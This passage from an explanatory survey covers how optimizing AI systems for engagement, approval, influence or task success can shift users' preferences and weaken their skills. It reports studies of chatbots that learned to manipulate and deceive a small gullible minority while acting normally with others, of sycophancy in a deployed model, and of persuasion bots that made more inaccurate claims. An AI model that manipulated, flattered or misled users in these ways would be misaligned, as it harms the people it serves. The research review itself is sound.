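*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used early simulations to test whether learning programs would find such strategies by themselves. The programs were meant to maximize only immediate reward. In one game, one action gave more reward now and the other gave more later, so a program that ignored the future would always choose the first. Some programs failed this test when an outer training process repeatedly copied the best performers, because that process favored behavior that had earned more reward over many steps. In a simple model of content recommendation, programs trained this way increased their reward by changing their user population. Even if designers make one part of a system ignore future reward, another part can therefore reintroduce the incentive to pursue it.

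To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learning programs between groups of users, so that no program benefited from the users it had changed. The programs then passed the test.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) simulates a system that recommends political content. In the simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because polarized users responded more reliably to the later ones.

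Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much different recommenders changed the tastes of simulated users. A list of numbers u describes each user's tastes, a matching list x describes each item, and the item's value to the user is the product uᵀx. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's tastes shift according to a published model of preference change.

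They compared these shifts with "natural shifts", which are how the same users' tastes would have changed under a recommender that picks at random. A recommender that maximized long-term engagement drove users' tastes to a single spot. One that maximized only immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less. Under the random recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

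To score a recommender, the researchers take the items users chose and compare what those items are worth by two sets of tastes:

D = expected sum over t of (x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu_t^safe)

Here u_t is the user's tastes under the recommender, and u_t^safe is the tastes they would have had under the random one. If a feed has turned a gardener into a fan of celebrity gossip, she may value a piece of gossip at 8 that she would have valued at 2 with her natural tastes, which adds 6 to the distance. On the paper's evaluation measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts. The penalized recommender still generated engagement.

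The researchers also trained a model on records of past choices to predict how users would change under a recommender they had not used before. Its predictions were almost as good as those based on the simulation's true rules. A company could, in principle, check a new recommender this way before releasing it, though it would have no known rules for real users to test the predictions against.

A random feed is also a debatable standard for what is natural, because someone with no feed at all might read a book or talk to a neighbor. Like the natural-shifts objective, the penalty discourages welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. A viewer who discovers a love of woodworking through recommended videos has departed from their natural tastes, just as the gossip fan has.

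In all these simulations, the researchers decided how users change and then found that a recommender exploits those changes. The results are good evidence about learning algorithms but not about people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this kind of undesirable influence occurs in practice.

### Experiments on real feeds

People who worry about recommenders often combine three claims: that feeds change attitudes, that they do so because the changed attitudes make people use the feed more, and that the company's training process selected the feed for this effect. The simulations build in users who change and become more profitable when they do, and show that the training process exploits this. Field experiments have mostly tested the first claim.

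During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for some users. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable change in attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

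Meta's ranking therefore kept people on the platforms longer without detectably changing their politics over those three months. That counts against the idea that a feed has to change attitudes to hold attention. It doesn't rule out an earlier effect, because the participants had already used the ranked feeds for years, and three months without them may not have been enough to reverse it.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the company's involvement. Volunteers who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms felt warmer toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who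 saw more felt colder by about the same amount. The change was small, but it took only ten days and went in both directions, which is quite convincing evidence that the posts caused it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and took more conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched away from it did not move comparably in the other direction. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may also help explain why turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had little effect.

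In the X experiment, engagement rose and attitudes changed, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The algorithm may choose posts that hold attention and shift attitudes only as a side effect. Researchers could test this by using different feeds to move two groups' attitudes apart, then giving both groups the same feed and comparing how much they use it. If both groups use it equally, the shift in attitudes doesn't increase engagement.

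Showing that the training process selected for the shift would take still more evidence. Researchers would need to train recommenders over short and long horizons on the same population and check whether the long-horizon ones move people toward more profitable tastes. Only the platforms can run that experiment at scale. A feed that changes attitudes as a side effect can do as much harm as one that profits from changing them, but the two need different fixes, because removing an incentive to change people does nothing about changes that were never profitable.

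### Chatbots trained on approval

The link between training and behavior is easier to study in chatbots, because researchers can train a small one themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots to get good ratings from users played by language models, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings.

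The chatbots learned harmful ways of pleasing users who rewarded them for it. In one conversation, a chatbot told a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to such tactics, the chatbots learned to recognize those users and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. The problem would hardly show up in an average over all users. Adding safety training or filtering the training data helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

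The researchers chose how gullible the simulated users were, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would reward such advice. It does show that the training method can find a small gullible minority if there is one. It shows less about lasting changes in what people want, since a chatbot can earn a high rating from an addict by approving of a craving he already has.

OpenAI gave a rare account of a similar problem in a product. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it first explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users'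 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

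This resembles a Goodhart failure caused by too much weight on the proxy, as with the hovering spacecraft. The evidence is weaker than in the spacecraft study because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish results for the rating signal alone. The episode shows that ratings can reward flattery, but it doesn't show that the flattery changed what people wanted.

### How people rate conversations that may harm them

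In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 1.5 million real conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai. Claude.ai is the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. Language models classified the conversations and summarized them in groups, so the researchers didn't read individual users' messages.

They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when that isn't their own view. It might write a public comment for them that doesn't express their values. In the grid experiments, bystander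 disempowerment instead meant a loss of control, measured in bits.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly counts conversations with the potential to disempower the user. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

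The chatbot seldom invented falsehoods and more often enthusiastically confirmed what users already suspected, for example that their colleagues or the government were persecuting them. Users then came back with larger claims for it to confirm. In other conversations, it told users that a partner was abusive, or it wrote their romantic messages for them word for word. Users usually asked for these judgments and scripts and rarely objected to them.

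A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. About 0.048% contained evidence that someone had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% that someone had acted against their own values. Some people had sent messages the chatbot drafted and immediately regretted it, saying the words weren't theirs. Most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them.

Sharma and colleagues think these last figures are probably too low, because people may regret something without returning to tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could make the rates too high. The classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels. These events are so rare that a few false alarms could greatly inflate the rates. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%.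 The study is better evidence that these patterns exist than of how common they are.

The most important result for training on approval comes from more than 500,000 conversations that people rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the share overall. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got more approval than average. So did conversations in which people had actually adopted distorted beliefs. But approval was well below average when people had acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own.

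This split makes sense if the conversation has changed the person who rates it. Someone who now believes in the plot is grateful to the chatbot for confirming it, as converted Bob would be, while someone who regrets a message still has the values it violated. But the researchers often used regret to identify such cases, so the low ratings there are partly a result of the method. People also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Some may have just liked getting a direct reply.

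Potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations over that year, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute this to any particular model. The mix of users who left ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The researchers then tested whether a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, would pass this bias on. They used one trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had a chatbot produce 32 answers to each, and picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the samples grew.

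That result is mildly reassuring, because raw user ratings would lead us to expect a rise. It also means the reward model gave little protection, even though it was trained partly to favor harmless answers. Picking the best of 32 answers to a single prompt is also weak optimization pressure compared with a full training run, in which a chatbot could learn to build a user's trust over many turns.

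### When a change of preference is welcome

People often want others to change them. They go to university, see therapists and ask friends to talk them out of things. A chatbot that never changed its users' preferences would be useless for much of this, and it would have to withhold true information that might change what they want.

Carroll and colleagues give an example about a personal trainer that makes the objection hard to avoid. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the nudge has energized her, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These values and the effects of the two actions are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people who think the app should leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

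No formula that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently. Under the constrained and unambiguous objectives, the system doesn't convert Bob, but it doesn't get Diana to be more active either. Under real-time reward, it does both. The numbers must therefore omit whatever makes one influence legitimate and the other not.

One candidate test is whether the new preferences rest on false beliefs, as Bob's do and Diana's don't. Sharma and colleagues include this test in their definition of disempowerment. It explains why telling a cook that the vegetables have spoiled is a legitimate way to change what they want. It doesn't settle cases where no fact is in dispute, such as a chatbot that gradually talks someone into caring more about money than about their friends. For those cases, Sharma and colleagues ask whether the new judgment is authentically the person's own, which is much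 harder to check, especially from a transcript.

Regret afterward is easier to observe but unreliable. Bob has no regrets after his conversion, and neither did most of the people who adopted distorted beliefs. The more completely a system changes someone, the less likely they are to complain. People can also regret a legitimate nudge, as Diana might when her legs hurt the next morning.

Consent given in advance avoids this problem, because the system hasn't yet influenced the person. Diana could tell the trainer on Sunday to ignore her protests on Tuesday, and Bob would never have agreed beforehand to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score events but not changes in preferences. They suggest extending the model to score those changes too.

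Even advance consent gives the earlier self authority over the later one, and that same authority caused lock-in when systems were scored by users' initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order her a burger. Her request would be the same whether she was giving in to a craving she had asked for help with or had thought it over and changed her mind.

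## Agents rewarded for influencing others

Some researchers have rewarded agents for actions that change what other agents do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made agents cooperate more in simple games. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the other agent, so it encourages helpful behavior only under certain conditions, mainly that the other agent can learn to ignore bad signals.

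### How the influence reward works

Jaques and colleagues add the influence reward to whatever the agent earns in the game:

r = α × e + β × c

Here e is the reward from the game, c is the influence reward, and α and β are their weights.

To calculate c, the program first takes the probabilities of the other agent's possible next actions, given what the influencer actually did. It then works out what those probabilities would have been if the influencer had acted differently, and averages them over everything the influencer might have done. This average describes how the other agent would behave if it didn't know the influencer's action. The reward is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, summed over all the other agents:

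c = Σ D[p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j)]

The influencer's action is a_k, the other agent's action is a_j, and s_j is the situation as the other agent sees it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities p differs from another set q:

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) × log₂(p(a)/q(a))

Suppose a sender at a fork points left or right equally often, and its partner goes the way it points 90% of the time. Someone who couldn't see the signal would expect the partner to go left half the time. When the sender points left, the chance rises from 50% to 90%, and the sender earns

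0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

If the partner ignored the signal, the two sets of probabilities would be the same and the sender would earn 0 bits.

A rare signal earns more than a common one. If the sender points left only one time in eight and the partner always follows, pointing left earns log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while pointing right earns only 0.19. The average is 0.54 bits, which is also the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

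Σ p(a_k) × D[p(a_j | a_k) ‖ p(a_j)] = H(a_j) − H(a_j | a_k) = I(a_k; a_j)

(This omits the situation s_j, which stays the same throughout.) An agent trained on the reward is therefore learning to make its actions as informative as possible about what others do next.

### Experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues expected influence to help agents cooperate because coordination seems to require it. For example, two robots carrying a table have to respond to each other's movements. They also expected agents to learn more easily, because each agent's learning signal gets noisier as more agents learn at once, and linking their actions can reduce that noise. They acknowledged that an agent might be able to influence another without cooperating.

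They tested the reward with five agents in two games. In Cleanup, agents have to clean a river before apples will grow, and in Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast. An agent in either game can gain in the short term by leaving the work or the restraint to others. These are the final total rewards for the whole group:

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
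| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal payoffs (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward did better than training on the game reward alone. None of them beat the earlier method in both games, although that method, unlike the influence reward, requires agents to see one another's rewards. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found, with five runs each. The researchers also left out any Harvest run in which an agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer picker raises the total.

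In one Cleanup run, only one agent earned the influence reward, and its movements came to signal whether there were apples, though nobody had programmed them to. The other agents wandered around while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after one. An agent that couldn't see the apples, such as one cleaning the river, could therefore tell whether any had appeared by watching whether the influencer moved. The influencer gained from this because the others changed their plans in response.

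However, in the best settings for this version of Cleanup, the influenced agents also earned a reward for being influenced. They may have followed the signals partly for that reason, so their attention doesn't by itself show that the signals helped them.

The message experiment avoids this problem. Each agent could send one symbol per step, and only its choice of symbol earned the influence reward. Its other actions earned only the game reward. Listeners therefore had no reason to act on a message unless it helped them collect apples. Across 100 combinations of settings and starting conditions, the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the messages were useful, although agents that were generally better at the game might also have been better at using messages.

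In Cleanup, agents did best when α was 0 for the choice of symbol, so that they chose messages only to gain influence. The messages were useful even though this proxy was the only reward for choosing them. Listeners didn't follow them blindly, and influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps.

In the third version, each agent learned to predict what the others would do and calculated its own influence from those predictions, so it no longer needed access to their programs. A system rewarded for influencing people would have to use such predictions, because it would have no access to their minds.

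In a smaller test, the agent's behavior looked even more like care. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either let it out or go on eating apples, which never ran out. An agent trained only on the game reward never opened the box. An agent trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of games, because the freed agent then behaved differently.

### The same reward for food and for harm

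The influence reward contains no term for the other agent's benefit. Suppose that one path at the fork leads to food, worth 1 to the partner, and the other to a trap, worth −1. The food is on each side equally often and only the sender can see it. If the partner always follows the signal, the sender earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit every time, wherever the signal leads:

| How often the signal points to food | Partner's average payoff | Sender's influence reward |
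|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1 bit |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1 bit |
| 0% | −1 | 1 bit |

Empowerment differs between the food and the trap because it measures how much control an agent has over its own future. A partner stuck in the trap has an empowerment of 0 bits, so a helper rewarded for the partner's empowerment has a reason to keep the partner out. The influence reward instead measures the sender's control over the partner, and Jaques and colleagues describe it as a form of empowerment over another agent's actions.

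*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the influence reward, which applies whether or not the target benefits, from empowerment, where the designer can choose whose empowerment an agent should increase. The choice matters because agents that each maximize their own empowerment may not cooperate. In the paper's simulation, two mechanically linked agents with this objective cooperated if they were about equally strong, but the stronger one dominated if they weren't.

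Freeing the trapped agent from the box increased both the influencer's influence and the trapped agent's options, so that test doesn't distinguish between rewarding influence and rewarding an increase in the other agent's options. The two objectives would favor different actions if an agent could gain influence by shutting another one in.

### When influence also helps the listener

If the signal always points to the trap, the partner can learn from experience to go the other way and find food every time. The sender still earns 1 bit, because the signal determines what the partner does. If the signal is right only half the time, the partner has no reason to pay attention to it.

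A partner that learns perfectly does at least as well as it would by guessing, but this doesn't give the sender a reason to be as helpful as possible. A perfect learner will follow a signal that is right 60% of the time, because that still beats guessing, and the sender gets the same reward as if it were right every time.

An imperfect learner gives the sender more reason to be reliable. Suppose the partner is noisily rational, with a reliability β of 2 (the β from goal inference, not the weight of the influence reward). It follows a signal that is always right 98% of the time, which earns the sender 0.87 bits. It follows a signal that is right 60% of the time only 69% of the time, which earns 0.11 bits. More useful signals then have more influence, which may be part of why the reward worked so well in the games.

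Jaques and colleagues explain the good results in a similar way. Their agents met repeatedly, so an agent that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence. They warn that this might not hold when agents interact only once. For example, a stranger who will never see a tourist again influences the tourist just as much by giving wrong directions as by giving good ones.

The listener also has to find out whether the advice was good. Someone who takes a supplement to prevent a rare disease will probably stay healthy with or without it, so they don't learn whether it works. A far more capable sender could exploit this by giving reliable advice on everything the listener can check, then using the trust it earns to influence them on matters they can't. Someone who gets correct weather forecasts from the sender every morning might accept its claim about their pension, even though they can't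 verify that claim for thirty years.

The listener can also refuse, and this matters because the bystander shut in the hallway couldn't. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest can fine each other, and an agent that moves away to avoid a fine changes its behavior without gaining from it.

Finally, the listener's idea of a benefit has to stay fixed. An apple is always worth one point in the games, so a sender can't gain influence by changing how much the listener values apples. But people's values can change, as when Bob comes to welcome the conspiracy theories he once objected to. When that happens, someone's continuing to listen is weak evidence that the advice serves them.

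### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Whether harmful influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and researchers don't agree on one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four elements that definitions draw on:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective, so the behavior is systematic rather than accidental. This doesn't require the system to have a mind.
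- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But it isn't clear how much they have to know, since someone may realize that a chatbot is influencing them without knowing what its developers trained it to do.

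It is hard to settle whether manipulation is always harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, partly through people's inertia. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's judgment is itself a harm. Manipulation also doesn't require lies. For example, a person who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about several real crashes.

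Of the four criteria, incentive is always met under the influence reward, because the agent earns points for influencing others. The other three depend on the situation. The agent that signaled when apples were present did no apparent harm. A sender that systematically led an unsuspecting partner into a trap would meet all four criteria. Jaques and colleagues report no manipulation in their experiments, but the games protected listeners in ways that might not carry over to people.

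### Experiments on persuading people

Recent persuasion experiments show what can happen when researchers optimize AI systems to influence people. They did not use the influence reward, so they can't show whether that reward produces manipulation. The systems tried to move people toward a particular position or action, whereas the influence reward would be just as high for moving people away from it.

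In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. To make some models more persuasive, they trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's belief. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

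With open models, this increased the shift in people's views by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The trade-off was larger between two versions of GPT-4o, where the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the chatbot made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it made an average of 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. That works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive chatbots, compared with about one in an average conversation.

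The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Persuasiveness mostly correlated with the number of claims, and chatbots that made many claims tended to get more of them wrong. The reward model predicted only changes in belief, so it didn't reward the chatbot for accuracy.

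A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on examples of persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and that 95.7% of its claims were above the accuracy threshold. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that developers can avoid much of the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

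Listeners may not notice when a persuader's claims are false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The models shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. But the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Without outside help, these listeners couldn't provide the check that protected agents in the games.

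Much of the models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They produced replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against AI. Limiting how much a system can tell someone at once might therefore reduce its influence without anyone having to judge which claims are true, but it would also hold back useful information.

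The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. A single conversation therefore had little lasting effect, good or bad, but people who talk to a chatbot every day might not have time to revert.

The influence reward counts changes in people's actions, not their beliefs, and the two can have different causes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies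 for getting them to sign.

A system optimized for action might therefore rely less on piling up claims, and the loss of accuracy in the 2025 experiments is a poor guide to what it would do instead. The effect on behavior was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The conversation may have prompted them to act on views they already held, while the changes in attitude came mostly from people who had not been supporters.

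## Tutors and assistants that raise success and weaken skill

Another proxy for care is a person's success at the current task, such as getting a correct answer or a working program. Designers can reward a tutor or assistant for the success people have with its help, but learners usually need to be able to succeed alone. A clear explanation improves both their results with help and their ability to work alone, while doing the work for them improves only their results with help. It can also leave them dependent on the helper, so that without it they do no better than if they had never had it, or do worse.

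In trials with people, AI help has weakened skill in some cases and improved it in others. High-school students who practiced math with an open chatbot did worse on a later test without it, while undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with a chatbot did better. These trials are good evidence that help can weaken skill. They are weak evidence about what happens when a system is optimized more strongly for people's success, because most of the tools were general chatbots that nobody had trained to maximize the success the researchers measured.

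### When doing the task pays better than teaching it

Suppose a helper succeeds at a task 95% of the time, while the person it helps starts at 50% and gains 5 percentage points with each practice. Over ten rounds, the expected number of successes is 9.5 if the helper does the task every time. If it lets the person practice every time, their chance of success rises from 50% in the first round to 95% in the tenth, for an expected total of 7.25.

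Now add ten more rounds, in which the helper may or may not still be there. If it is, it does the task either way. If it isn't, a person who has practiced succeeds every time, and one who hasn't is still at 50%. These are the expected successes:

| | First ten rounds | Next ten, helper stays | Next ten, helper gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper does the task | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Person practices | 7.25 | 9.5 | 10 |

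Practice costs 2.25 successes at first and gains 5 later if the helper is gone. If p is the chance of losing the helper, practice is better when

5p > 2.25, or p > 0.45

This assumes that a person left alone at 50% learns nothing from the next ten rounds. If they improve by 5 points a round then too, they can expect 7.25 successes instead of 5, and the threshold rises to about 82%. The threshold falls if they will be alone for longer. If they will be alone for a hundred rounds and won't improve, having practiced adds 50 successes, so a 4.5% chance of losing the helper is enough to justify the practice.

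These thresholds describe what is good for the person. If a helper is rewarded only for success while it is present, its reward leaves out the last column, so over these twenty rounds it would do the task itself even if it were certain to disappear.

A less capable helper would behave better under the same reward. If it succeeded only 70% of the time, doing the task would produce 7 successes in the first ten rounds, fewer than the 7.25 from letting the person practice. Letting the person practice would then both earn more reward and build more skill. Dependence is a Goodhart failure in this example because maximizing the reward conflicts with building the person's skill only when the helper gets better at the task.

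A longer planning horizon can help here, because a trained person eventually does better than a helper that fails one time in twenty. The difference is 0.05 successes a round, which makes up for the 2.25 lost successes after 45 rounds. If the helper never failed, the trained person could not make up that loss over any horizon.

### Practicing math with two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot that would give answers with one that withheld them. Nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven and had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's math.

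Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes three groups of students. One group practiced with textbooks and notes. The second also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and guided students with hints.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without a chatbot, but scored 17% worse on a later test of the same topic. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly, and their test scores matched those of students without a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

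Practice scores would have misled a school that was deciding whether to give its students GPT Base. They would have been more useful for choosing between the two chatbots, because GPT Tutor's students scored higher in practice and it did less damage. But even GPT Tutor's students showed the milder form of dependence, since they got more than twice as many practice problems right with the chatbot and did no better without it.

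### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

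All 26 people with the assistant finished both programs, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%, according to a chart in a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 17%, but a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is 15.4%. If the assistant had no effect on learning, a gap this large would occur in about one study in a hundred. The average time was about 23 minutes with the assistant and 25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

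The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them to debug.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups by how they had used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
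| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 26 points higher. The two top scorers let it write their code, but then questioned it until they understood the result. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who cared more about learning may have both asked more questions and studied the code more carefully.

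### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use AI, and about two-thirds of that half did.

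On a test taken right afterward without AI, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a second test about a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. These gains equal about a third of a question on the first test, which had five questions, and half a question on the second, which had ten.

In this trial, students learned more than their work with AI showed. Their essays were hardly better than the control group's while they had AI, but the essays they wrote a week later without it had a clearer style and were more relevant to the question. Students who had used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains, while those who had used it mainly to write for them produced better essays in the first session but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

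Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments. The average is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. GPT Base lowered scores by 0.19, while an AI tutor built around a course's own text raised them by 0.34. Losses often occurred where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acted as a coach.

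An earlier experiment fits this pattern. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people, reports a 17% learning gain in math with ChatGPT-written help, compared with 1.85% with no help. It found no statistically significant difference between ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints.

Different incentives may also explain some of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone $150, whatever they scored. Contractor and Reyes told students they would be tested on the topic and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. People might use the same chatbot to learn when they expect to need the knowledge and to finish quickly when they don't. Neither study varied the payment, but doing so would be an easy way to test this explanation.

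### Skills people already have

Experts can also lose a skill through lack of use. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues found patterns consistent with skill loss among endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera) after routinely working with AI. This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than a randomized comparison of doctors with and without AI.

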